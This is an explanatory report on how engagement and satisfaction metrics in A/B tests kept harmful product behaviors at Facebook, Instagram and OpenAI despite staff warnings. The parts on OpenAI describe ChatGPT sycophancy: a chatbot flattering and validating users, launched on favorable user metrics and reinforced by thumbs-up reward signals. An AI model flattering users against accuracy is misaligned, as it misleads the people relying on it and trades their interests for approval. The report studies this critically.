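# When User Satisfaction Metrics Keep Behaviors That Safety Staff Have Flagged

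## How product changes are approved, and how a metric can block a fix

Companies that run social media feeds and chatbots change them constantly, and they decide which changes to keep largely by testing them on a sample of users and measuring the response. Staff sometimes warn that a behavior of the product is harmful or wrong, for example that a feed pushes inflammatory posts to the top or that a chatbot flatters people who need candor. Such a warning, once recorded or reported, is called a flag. A test may show that removing the flagged behavior would make people use the product less or like it less. Lock-in occurs when the behavior stays because removing it would lower a metric used to decide launches. Documented disputes of this kind have arisen at Facebook, at Instagram and at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

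### From proposal to launch

Most launch decisions rest on the A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to the existing version of a product (the control) or a changed version (the treatment) and compares what they do. *Introduction and Motivation* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020), the opening chapter of a textbook on such tests, describes how a Microsoft employee suggested longer headlines for the ads on Bing, the company's search engine, in 2012. The idea sat in a backlog for more than six months, until a developer coded it and tested it on randomly chosen users. Within hours, revenue was so high that it triggered an automatic alert for a possible error, but the increase was real. Revenue rose 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the measures of user experience did not get significantly worse.

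OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a postmortem on a faulty update, describes how the company approves a new version of its chatbot. Engineers try many small adjustments to a model's training separately, then combine them into one candidate. They run offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of problems in areas such as math, coding and chat that need no live users. Experienced model designers also talk with the candidate at length, a step the company calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations come next. Some are launch-blocking, meaning that failing one can be enough to stop the release, but in the spring of 2025 these dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Tests for deception and for hallucination (a model's invented facts) served more to track progress. A candidate that gets this far goes to a small number of users in an A/B test, and then someone decides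 whether to launch it. If the launch goes badly, the company can order a rollback, which returns users to an earlier version.

The order of these steps is less settled than it looks in the list. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, places the vibe check for one 2025 update after the A/B test. The order matters because staff who object before the test are helping to choose a candidate, but if they object afterward, they are asking colleagues to give up a version that users have already preferred.

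*How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) describes a simpler procedure at Facebook. A team trained a new model, tried it on a small group of users, and measured likes, comments and shares, according to Krishna Gade, who managed engineering for the news feed from 2016 to 2018. If the model cut engagement too much, the company discarded it. Otherwise, the company deployed it and staff kept monitoring its numbers. Teams followed this routine both for models that reordered posts and for models meant to catch content that broke Facebook's rules, so a model built to reduce harm could be discarded if it cut engagement too much.

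### What the companies measure

An engagement metric measures how much people use a product. The best known is daily active users, the number of different people who use it on a given day; others include sessions and time spent. Facebook teams long worked to raise L6/7, the fraction of people who had logged in on six of the previous seven days. A satisfaction metric measures how much people say they like a product. One example comes from the thumbs-up button under ChatGPT answers. OpenAI's A/B tests use both kinds of metric, combining thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices between answers with patterns of use. The company has also used thumbs ratings in training as part of a reward signal, a score that steers the model toward answers that rate highly. User preferences can therefore shape a model well before anyone decides whether to launch it.

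A guardrail metric is a measure that a change may not worsen beyond a set limit, whatever else it improves. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) give an example from Spotify, where they work, in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. An experiment aims to increase the minutes of music people play, and podcast minutes are the guardrail, so that music does not gain minutes merely by taking them from podcasts. Before the test, the team picks a margin, which is the largest fall in podcast minutes it will accept. If *d* is the change's true effect on a metric and *m* is the margin, the team wants evidence that *d* > 0 for music and *d* > −*m* for podcasts.

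Guardrails can work well. In an experiment that Bing engineers described, adding links under the ads raised revenue but worsened measures of user engagement. The engineers showed fewer ads per search to offset the space the links took up, and kept a gain of tens of millions of dollars a year with no net effect on users.

But a guardrail protects only the metrics a company chooses. By Hao's account, Facebook protected engagement, and a safety fix was one more change that might reduce it. A company could use the same statistical method to guard a measure of harm, if it has one. Some guardrails also allow exceptions. *AgentX* (2026) describes an industrial recommender system in which a change that breaches a guardrail goes to human reviewers, who can still approve it if the gain is large enough. Outsiders often can't tell who may make such exceptions, or on what grounds. Schultzberg and colleagues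 say that the rules of thumb behind launch decisions are seldom transparent and often vary from team to team.

The flagged behavior in the chatbot cases is mostly sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users when accuracy or their interests call for something else. For example, if someone describes a plan to quit a steady job and sell novelty candles, a sycophantic chatbot might call the plan inspired without asking how they will pay the rent. It may also repeat a user's false beliefs, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out. Sycophancy is hard to measure with satisfaction metrics because the user being flattered is also the one rating the response.

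### Why companies rely on usage numbers

Product teams learn to trust experiments over expert judgment partly because most of their own ideas fail when tested. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they targeted. It also cites a count of roughly 12,000 experiments at Google in 2009, about 10 percent of which led to business changes. The textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu ranks randomized experiments near the top of its hierarchy of evidence and personal opinion, "often expert", near the bottom. A safety team's flag is usually treated as expert opinion, so it starts at a disadvantage even when the people reviewing it care about users.

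The other reason is that people tend to come back to what is useful. Kohavi and colleagues made sessions per user the key metric for Bing, reasoning that satisfied users visit more often. OpenAI gives the same justification in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It says it cares less about time spent than about whether people get done what they came for, but it also watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified in February 2026 that it is a "basic assumption" that people use valuable things more, according to Education Week's *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026). This is true of a great many products, and a company that ignored it would risk making things people don't want.

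Usage can still go up for bad reasons. Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug that gave some Bing users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and because the ads now looked better than the results. To see what had gone wrong, the engineers split the monthly total into parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

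The bug had inflated the last factor, which should be small in a good search engine, as long as people find what they came for. This is why sessions per user was chosen as the number to raise. The engineers expected frustrated users to leave for a competitor over time, turning the short-term gain into a loss.

That reasoning depends on users noticing that the product has failed them. People who can't find a web page notice at once, but people flattered by a chatbot may leave pleased and come back the next day, as may people with a scrolling habit they would like to break. At the February trial Mark Lanier, the lawyer for a young woman suing Meta, asked Zuckerberg whether people tend to use something more if it is addictive. "I'm not sure what to say to that," Zuckerberg answered, adding that he did not think it applied. Whether or not it applies to Instagram, it applies to the metric, because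 a return visit counts the same whether value or compulsion produced it. OpenAI conceded a version of this in August 2025, when it wrote that it was working to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether users liked an answer in the moment.

### Three forms of lock-in

Companies sometimes launch a flagged behavior because it did well in tests. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after giving more weight to good user metrics than to testers' sense that something was off.

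In other cases, staff propose a fix for behavior that is already live, and the company weakens or rejects the fix because it lowers a metric. In 2017 Facebook's chief product officer, Chris Cox, set up a task force to find out whether maximizing engagement was contributing to political polarization. Hao reports that the group found a correlation and concluded that reducing polarization would lower engagement. It proposed remedies, such as recommending a wider range of groups for people to join, and conceded that some of them were "antigrowth". Facebook did not adopt most of the proposals, and the task force disbanded.

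A company can also ship a fix and then reverse it. Fortune (2026) reported that devoted users had once saved GPT-4o from removal, when it was already notorious for agreeableness, before OpenAI set its retirement for February 13, 2026. Reversing a fix is harder to classify than refusing to ship one, because the company may be responding to a drop in usage or to anger from a small, vocal group, and both can happen in the same week.

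Not every rejected fix is a case of lock-in. Managers may doubt that the harm exists, or the fix may work badly. A filter that removes a thousand harmless posts for every dangerous one will lower engagement, and in that case the fall is a fair sign that the filter is a bad one. To call something lock-in, one has to know that the metric was the reason. Four questions help to settle that:

1. What did staff flag, and who flagged it?
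2. Which metric moved, and by how much?
3. Who decided, and what did they decide?
4. What happened later?

Few accounts of these decisions are complete. A former Facebook AI researcher told Hao that users who engaged with melancholy posts could easily slide into ever more negative material. The researcher's team proposed that the ranking stop maximizing engagement alone for these users, but leadership hesitated. The account doesn't name the leaders or give an engagement figure. Hao writes that employees later learned to drop projects that met resistance, since their pay and reviews depended on completing projects. A Facebook spokesperson said she could find no documentation of the proposal. The story is plausible and fits the pattern, but it is weak evidence on its own.

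### How far to trust the evidence

Company postmortems are most credible when they admit mistakes, but they can leave out important facts. OpenAI had no obvious motive to invent its admission that it launched an update despite its testers' doubts and that this was "the wrong call". But it published no figures from the A/B test and named none of the people who made the decision. OpenAI also wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on Slack, the office messaging service, to discuss that problem, which someone who read only the postmortem would not know. The two accounts could both be accurate if the discussion never entered the formal record of the test.

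Leaked internal documents have the advantage of predating the public dispute. Hao's account of the polarization task force relies on a mid-2018 document, reviewed by the Wall Street Journal, whose author was writing to colleagues and had no public argument to win yet. But a memo records only what one employee or team thought at the time. It seldom shows what the executives who read it thought, and the person who leaks it chooses what to leave out.

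Court filings quote many more documents, but lawyers choose the quotations to support their case. American school districts are suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google over harm to students. In November 2025 their lawyers filed a 235-page brief, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), to oppose the companies' request to end the case without a trial. Some of its quotations are damning, such as a Meta researcher's "IG [Instagram] is a drug". When deciding that request, the judge may not weigh the evidence or assess credibility, and must draw every reasonable inference in the plaintiffs' favor, so a ruling that lets the case go on does not confirm their reading of any document. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, noted that the underlying Meta documents were not public and that Meta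 opposed unsealing them. Meta objects on its website to "snippets of conversations or cherry-picked quotes". Outright misquotation seems unlikely, since Meta's lawyers can check every line against the original. The larger risk is that a quotation is accurate but the surrounding pages would change its meaning.

Zuckerberg had told Congress that he did not give Instagram's team goals to increase the time people spend on the app. When a lawyer confronted him in court with internal papers that seemed to contradict this, he said that the company had once had such goals and had moved away from them. The Daily Journal reported that jurors also saw later "milestones" projecting that daily use of Instagram would rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026, and that Zuckerberg described time spent as a "proxy" for value. It is now hard to dispute that the goals existed, but Zuckerberg and the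 lawyer disagree about what the later milestones were for.

Press interviews can uncover conversations that nobody wrote down. Hill and Valentino-DeVries spoke with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and some anonymously for fear of losing their jobs. Anonymous sources may hold grudges, and outsiders cannot question them. Their claims are more credible when the reporters state how many people support them, as they often do, and more credible still when a source with the opposite interest agrees. OpenAI's managers and the employees who spoke to the Times disagree about what staff had flagged before the April 2025 launch, but both say the company gave favorable user numbers more weight than the testers' unease.

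## Facebook's news feed, 2018 to 2020

In January 2018 Facebook adopted "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) as a new measure for ranking its news feed, the scrolling list of posts where people spend most of their time on the site. MSI credits a post for the comments, shares and reactions it draws, especially between friends and family. Executives presented it as a change that would benefit users but reduce the time they spent on the site. Company researchers soon warned that MSI rewarded outrage, and by 2020 Mark Zuckerberg was weighing their proposed fixes against the drop in MSI they would cause.

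### What MSI was for and how it worked

Zuckerberg announced on January 11 that the feed would favor friends, family and groups over businesses and media. He wrote that watching video or reading news was too often "just a passive experience", according to Nieman Lab's *Facebook drastically changes News Feed to make it “good for people”* (2018), and cited research suggesting that passive consumption was worse for well-being than contact with other people. He predicted that time spent and some measures of engagement would fall. Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, warned that pages whose posts drew few reactions or comments could lose the most reach.

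Employees discussed a second motive among themselves, the fear that users might eventually leave altogether. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to show that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that people had been writing fewer original posts for years. In a training video, one employee gave both reasons, an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video and the likelihood that people would quit an app that was bad for them.

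The two motives are compatible, but they made MSI hard to interpret. It was supposed to measure well-being but was also an engagement metric, so anyone who later defended it could say they were defending users. Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff from October 2021, describes the change as heavily driven by research on well-being. But Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, testified as an expert in a New Mexico case against the company that it used the term to track engagement and that it misled users, according to MLex's *For Meta, ‘meaningful' interactions linked to engagement, expert tells N.M. court*.

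An internal point system defined which interactions counted as meaningful:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then raised or lowered the score depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before multipliers, two significant comments were worth as much as 60 likes. The point values Hagey and Horwitz list don't distinguish between kind and furious comments. Employees later worked on that problem. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues' directory of documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen, lists a note on filtering bullying comments out of MSI and another on reducing the effect of angry reactions on ranking.

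The change succeeded by the company's own measures. In tests run in August 2018, time spent was down, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the collapse in comments had slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, within months of the launch, many said that the quality of their feeds had fallen.

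### The 50 million hours

Facebook did accept one large loss of use in this period. With its results for the last quarter of 2017, Facebook (2018) announced changes that had cut time spent on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. Zuckerberg told investors on January 31 that this was about 5% of the total, according to Fox Business' *Facebook Inc. (FB) Q4 2017 Earnings Conference Call Transcript* (2018). That is about two minutes a day for each of Facebook's 1.4 billion daily users.

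The fall of 50 million hours is genuine, but it took place in the last three months of 2017, before MSI. Zuckerberg attributed it to new video recommendations and other changes in quality, which meant showing fewer viral videos. Meta (2023), formerly Facebook, told senators that the ranking change announced in 2018 had produced the fall, which doesn't fit the dates. The company may have thought of the video changes and MSI as a single program, but the figure doesn't measure the effect of MSI.

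The video changes reduced time spent on Facebook, and David Wehner, the chief financial officer, said that changes to product quality had also contributed to a fall of 700,000 daily users in the United States and Canada from the previous quarter. Meta later told the senators that it had also lost billions of dollars in market value and still regarded the change as a success. So Facebook could ship a change that lowered its headline numbers.

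Zuckerberg also gave investors a commercial reason for the change. He said people will sit through an ad to see something they care about, but someone who stumbles on a viral video tends to skip the video when an ad appears. He added that time spent by itself had never been the most important driver of the business. The company gave up some passive viewing in the hope of more interaction, and it later hesitated to sacrifice that interaction.

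### Warnings about outrage and reshares

In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook official that the new ranking favored divisive material. One BuzzFeed post, a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or fought with one another about race. News videos and articles about animals did poorly by comparison, and Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

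Peretti had a business interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year. But a team of Facebook data scientists cited his complaint in a memo and wrote that the company's approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

Political parties made similar complaints. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team said its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement, and parties in Taiwan and India gave similar accounts. These accounts are useful evidence about incentives, but a party that has become more negative has an obvious reason to blame somebody else, and the Polish figure is the party's own estimate.

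The researchers found better grounds for concern in Facebook's data. In November 2019, according to CBS News, one of them wrote that shares, angry reactions and "haha" reactions were consistently much more frequent on low-quality political news, misinformation about politics and health, and anti-vaccine posts. The 2018 point system counted each of these signals as at least five likes. The next month, a researcher wrote that people were posting "ever more outrageous things" to get the comments and reactions that the ranking system used as a sign of quality. Others found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares.

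None of this measures how much the MSI ranking change increased anger on Facebook. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024), which examines the news links that users engaged with, argues that a change of this kind may well increase engagement, ideological segregation and the spread of low-quality information together. The argument is plausible, but 2018 was politically eventful, so a pattern in the data that fits the ranking change could have other causes.

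Facebook's researchers had claimed that MSI changed what publishers and parties chose to post and spread the angriest posts further. The company's replies mostly addressed a broader accusation, that Facebook had divided America, and made reasonable points against it. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In the October 2021 memo, the company added that polarization had fallen in a number of countries with high social media use, and that misinformation also circulates on messaging apps that don't rank content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came close to accepting the researchers' narrower claim. He told the Journal that any optimization will be "exploited or taken advantage of" in some ways, and that Facebook had an integrity team (staff who work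 to reduce harmful or misleading content) to find those ways and limit them.

### Downstream MSI

That team concentrated on how the ranking treated reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the person who first posted them. Colleagues later focused on a component called downstream MSI. When the system decided whether to show someone a post, it predicted how likely that person was to interact with it, and it also predicted how much commenting and sharing the post would set off as it passed from person to person afterward. A high prediction for those later interactions raised the post in the feed. In simplified form:

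score for a viewer = predicted interaction by the viewer + *w* × predicted interaction further down the chain

Here *w* is the weight on the second, downstream term. A photo of someone's new baby might score high on the first term and get almost nothing from the second, because few people outside the family will reshare it. A false story about discarded ballots could get a large boost from the second term, even for a viewer who was only mildly interested, because it might start arguments among strangers several reshares away. The formula could therefore reward those arguments, even though the change was meant to bring friends and family together.

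The proposed fix was to reduce or remove the downstream weight. In early tests on civic content (posts about politics and public affairs) and health content, this helped reduce the spread of false material. Facebook made the change for both categories in spring 2020.

Limiting the fix to civic and health posts meant that software had to recognize them first. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal note, describes why this was a problem in countries at risk of violence. The classifier, a model that sorts posts by type, missed much of the civic content there. Staff therefore planned a month-long test in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, with one small group of users as a control and three others receiving different treatments:

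- a speed limit on posts moving quickly down a chain of reshares;
- a demotion for posts at least two reshares deep;
- removal of the downstream boost from all content, whatever its subject.

The staff thought that such measures would also be easier to defend, because nobody would have to judge individual posts. They already had evidence that demoting deep reshares reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. They intended the measures for crises and planned to judge them by their effect on misinformation and inflammatory posts, and on "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions".

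In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed to Zuckerberg extending the removal of the downstream boost beyond civic and health posts and the few countries where Facebook was already making changes. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote to colleagues afterward. She reported that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

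That condition works like a guardrail metric with no stated margin, because Stepanov did not record how large a loss would count as material. The choice of metric also made the condition unusually hard to meet. MSI counts comments and reshares, and the downstream boost existed to select posts that would generate them, so removing the boost would probably lower MSI unless people interacted just as much with the posts that replaced them. A fall in MSI might mean that users were losing something they valued or only that the fix had reached the posts it was aimed at, and the metric doesn't show which.

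Haugen told a Senate subcommittee in October 2021 that Zuckerberg "chose to not remove downstream MSI in April of 2020", according to Good Morning America. Her claim is slightly stronger than Stepanov's account, in which Zuckerberg allowed testing and left the narrower civic and health change in place. Haugen also suggested that Zuckerberg had turned down such options for Myanmar, but the documents that Hagey and Horwitz read list Myanmar among the countries where Facebook was already making changes. Stepanov's memo is the better evidence on the meeting because she wrote it at the time, though it is one participant's summary of what Zuckerberg said.

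### "P(Bad for the World)"

Experiments later in 2020 show the effect of a metric more directly, because the team that ran them wrote down why it changed course. In *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (New York Times, 2020), Roose, Isaac and Frenkel reported that Facebook had asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call a post "bad for the world" if it had reached many people, which alarmed some employees.

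The team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world. The project's name, "P(Bad for the World)", is the usual notation for the probability of that answer. In the first experiment, the feed demoted posts with a high predicted probability. Objectionable posts became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The team wrote in its internal summary, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions." It then tried a different approach.

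In the second experiment the team demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. More objectionable material stayed in people's feeds than under the first version, and neither sessions nor time spent fell. Facebook approved this version.

According to the summary, the team weakened the demotion because sessions fell, and the results were otherwise good. Protecting accurate news would have been a respectable reason to weaken it. People may call a post bad for the world because it is false or cruel, but also because it accurately reports a massacre, and a feed that buried such reports would be worse. Users themselves had judged the posts harmful, so staff could not easily be accused of imposing their own taste. Facebook has not made public who approved the weaker version or how far sessions fell. Without the size of the fall, outsiders cannot judge whether the loss of use Facebook avoided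 was serious enough to justify giving up some of the benefit.

Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said that no change to the news feed is "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent" and that the people who had talked to the Times had no authority over decisions. His first statement can be true without contradicting this account, since the team was worried about sessions rather than time spent, and a metric can decide a close call without being the only consideration. Whether the sources had authority over decisions has little bearing on a written summary of test results.

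Several employees told the Times that to get a fix for something like misinformation approved, they often had to show that it would not hurt Facebook's growth or anger powerful partisans. However, Meta told senators in 2023 that many product changes go through an "Integrity Review" before launch, and that it would not consider a team successful if its changes raised both engagement and problematic content. When Senator Chris Coons asked how the company resolved conflicts between its main goals and its integrity metrics, and who made those decisions, Meta replied that its goals were set up to build "the best app over the long term", but did not name a person or describe a rule.

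### The boost for news quality after the election

In the days after the November 2020 presidential election, employees showed Zuckerberg that false claims about the vote were spreading widely. They proposed giving more weight to "news ecosystem quality", a secret score Facebook gave publishers based on signals about the quality of their journalism. The score normally played a minor part in ranking. Zuckerberg agreed, according to three people with knowledge of the decision. Large mainstream outlets such as CNN and NPR became more visible, while partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible.

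Some employees wanted to keep what they called the "nicer news feed". Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, told reporters that there had "never been a plan" to make the measures permanent. John Hegeman, who oversaw the feed, said Facebook might undo the experiments but would study them. Facebook (2020) told senators in written answers dated December 23 that it was still evaluating whether to keep any of its election measures. Meta confirmed in 2023 that the boost had been temporary and said it could use the boost again.

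The October 2021 memo defends ending the emergency measures in general, comparing them to closing all of a town's roads because of a threat in one neighborhood. For example, Facebook had limited the reach of live videos that might concern the election, which also limited many harmless ones. The company kept some measures until February 2021 and made others permanent, including a halt to recommending political groups.

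The comparison fits the limits on live video better than it fits the news boost, which ranked some publishers higher and others lower without holding back any type of post. Still, a permanent boost would have let one company use a secret score to influence which newspapers people read, and even someone who doesn't care about growth could object to that. The Times was one of the outlets that gained from the boost, so its description of a calmer feed deserves some caution.

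This is also a weaker example of lock-in than the two before it. Employees who wanted to keep the boost did not know how it would affect time spent, and no published document gives a fall in a metric as the reason for ending it.

### Objections about political bias

Fear of political bias stopped other proposals and could block even a fix that would not reduce engagement. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes a review process that staff nicknamed "Eat Your Veggies". Every significant new integrity change to ranking needed approval from engineering managers and from the policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments. Disputes went to Zuckerberg. Lindsey Shepard, who helped set up the process, said it addressed a reasonable concern that overzealous engineers might let their politics influence the platform.

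Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, played a large part in these reviews. People who heard him said one of his concerns was that some changes would mostly affect conservatives. The integrity staff had found more accounts and publishers on the American far right than on the far left, so even a seemingly neutral rule against clickbait headlines reduced the reach of conservative material more. An unequal effect like this can come from a biased filter or from an accurate one applied to groups that behave differently, and executives accused of bias had reason to avoid both. Kaplan said that he was trying to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the process and that he had approved some changes.

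The best-documented dispute concerned "Sparing Sharing", a proposal to reduce the influence of hyperactive users. Someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts affected the ranking far more than someone who did so with 15, and the hyperactive accounts were much more partisan on average. Some were on the site for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. Kaplan and others objected that the change might punish innocent enthusiasts. In one account, the example given was a Girl Scout troop promoting its cookies, though Kaplan did not remember using it. None of the reported objections was about a loss of engagement. Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and told the team to go ahead but to weaken the change by 80%. People briefed on the meeting said he also asked them not to bring him something like that again.

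Roose and colleagues report two similar disputes from 2020. The first was over "correct the record", a tool that would have notified people that they had interacted with false news and sent them to a fact-check. Two people familiar with the discussions said that policy executives vetoed its expansion because the notices would go disproportionately to people who shared stories from right-wing sites. The second was over a model to demote "hate bait", posts that break no rule but provoke many hateful comments. Facebook used the model only on groups after the policy team found that applying it to pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers.

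Rosen disputed both accounts. He said that "correct the record" had worked less well than Facebook hoped. He argued that the hate-bait model could punish publishers for comments they didn't write, and that an opponent could get a page penalized by spamming it with abuse. The danger of such spamming is real, whatever the policy team's motives were. Rosen also denied that either project had been shelved because of politics or because it reduced use of Facebook.

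Some proposals faced two objections. The polarization task force had called some of its own ideas "antigrowth", and Kaplan called efforts to make conversation more civil "paternalistic". It is therefore hard to say which objection hindered them more. In September 2018 managers reorganized the feed team and told employees that priorities were moving "away from societal good to individual value". If users wanted to see hostile posts that broke no specific rule, Facebook would not suppress them.

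### Less weight on engagement in politics

In August 2021, about sixteen months after Stepanov's meeting, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests in which the feed put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said the company now felt that, for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. User surveys and criticism of Facebook's role before the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, had encouraged the change. Stepanov's team had asked Facebook to remove the downstream boost from posts on all subjects, but the new tests limited the loss of engagement to political content, where Facebook had already accepted some of that loss in 2020.

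Facebook went further in the following years. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) finds that the company's changes made news much less visible, especially news from low-quality sources, and that neither a smaller supply of news nor a loss of interest among users accounts for the decline. After Facebook ended the policy in 2025, reactions to news rose, particularly to news from low-quality sources.

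## Instagram's protections for teenagers

Meta also owns Instagram, where anyone can follow a public account but the owner of a private account must approve each follower. In 2019 a company researcher recommended that every teenager's account start out private. The growth team, whose job was to increase the number of users, forecast that Instagram would lose many teenage users as a result, and Meta did not apply the setting to all teenagers' accounts until the end of 2024. During the same period, Meta tested hiding the number of likes on posts, saw a small drop in use and ad revenue, and made the change optional.

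Most of the evidence comes from the school districts' brief, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment*, which combines quotations from internal documents and sworn testimony with the lawyers' allegations. In February 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the districts' case before trial, according to AEI, a think tank, but her ruling did not endorse the lawyers' account.

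### Private by default

In the fall of 2019, Meta interviewed Instagram users in Los Angeles for about an hour each. Unwanted contact upset them most, especially sexual messages, and almost all thought that new and younger users should start with private accounts. One 14-year-old had, at age 11, answered a message offering a $500 gift card, and the sender had then threatened to stalk the child. The lead researcher recommended making all teenagers' accounts private and letting only their connections tag them, mention them or add them to group messages.

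Meta asked the growth team how this would affect usage. One person wrote, "This will likely smash engagement," and asked what the rationale was. A private account reaches fewer people, so a new user makes connections more slowly and has less reason to return.

In March 2020 researchers outlined two options: Instagram could make all teenagers' new accounts private by default, or it could encourage teenagers to choose private accounts, which carried "less risk to engagement metrics". According to testimony quoted in the brief, the growth team had calculated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year under the first option. Someone reviewing the data wrote that removing unwanted interactions this way would probably create "a potentially untenable problem with engagement and growth".

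In April, the same month Zuckerberg declined to remove the downstream boost across Facebook's feed, the researchers learned that Instagram would not create new default interaction settings for private accounts. The quoted wording concerns who may contact an account that is already private. The lawyers read it more broadly, as a refusal to make accounts private by default.

The researchers then published an internal note supporting the decision, arguing that blocking tags, mentions and messages from strangers would cut off an important way for new users to form good connections. This is a fair point about a young musician looking for an audience, for example. But the note is poor evidence of what the researchers believed, because the lawyers quote a request for "a story that frames our decision that we've already made", and one of the researchers privately wrote that Meta should "man up and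 default people".

The conflict was clearest in August 2020, when Meta's policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended "Launch Now" and only the growth team recommended against it. The growth team forecast a 2.2% loss of daily active teenagers within five years, which one employee called "HUGE". Meta did not launch the default that year. In later internal messages, employees gave growth as the reason, and one wrote that "the growth impact was too high". Few cases of lock-in have such direct documentation of the reason, although the forecast was not the only objection. A member of the growth team had also complained that the proposal was "never really about increasing safety" and was meant to win good publicity.

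Meta also had an estimate that private accounts would have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages, according to a slide and testimony that the lawyers cite. The lawyers multiply this by 365 and allege that a year's delay allowed 1.9 billion unwanted interactions between adults and minors. This total is much less reliable than the daily figure because it depends on the default taking full effect at once, although the option outlined in March 2020 covered only new accounts. The lawyers also count every unwanted sender as an adult, although the daily figure, as they first present it, isn't limited to adults.

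### From a preselected option to Teen Accounts

In March 2021 Meta announced that adults would no longer be able to message teenagers who didn't follow them. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), in defense of the company's record, recounts that the same year it made new accounts private by default for Americans under 16. Meta also sent notifications encouraging those already on Instagram to switch to private accounts.

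Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, testified that the new setting was not a true default. New users chose an account type on a screen where "private" was already selected. She said the original plan had covered all users. The version that launched left out existing accounts and older teenagers, and it could not protect children who had claimed to be older.

One employee complained internally that the change badly hurt teenagers' use of Instagram and had "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics". The lawyers use this message to argue that Meta mainly wanted to look good to regulators. The message also gives some support to the growth team's doubts about the safety benefit, though a preselected option shown only to new users is a weak test of a full default. In a July 2021 survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances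 on Instagram in the previous week.

Some of the later failures had nothing to do with a metric. In February 2022 employees discovered that half of all message requests to teenagers still came from adults. The software did not block senders who had given no age or whose age it could not predict. Meta would still have had this problem if it had accepted all the user losses that the growth team forecast.

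Meta announced Teen Accounts in September 2024. They are private by default, and users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the protections. By the end of the year Meta had extended the private default to existing teenage users. This was about five years after the researcher's recommendation and four after five teams had asked for an immediate launch. The lawyers could not properly investigate how well Teen Accounts work, because the deadline for gathering evidence had passed. The figures they cite therefore don't show whether Instagram lost teenage users as forecast.

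Meta has been adding protections for years, as it says. In 2023 it accused the states suing it of using "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents" and said it had more than 30 tools to support teenagers and their parents, according to JURIST's *NYT and WSJ* (2023). Those tools rebut the charge that Meta did nothing, but they don't explain why it delayed one particular tool after most of the teams consulted had asked for it.

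### Project Daisy

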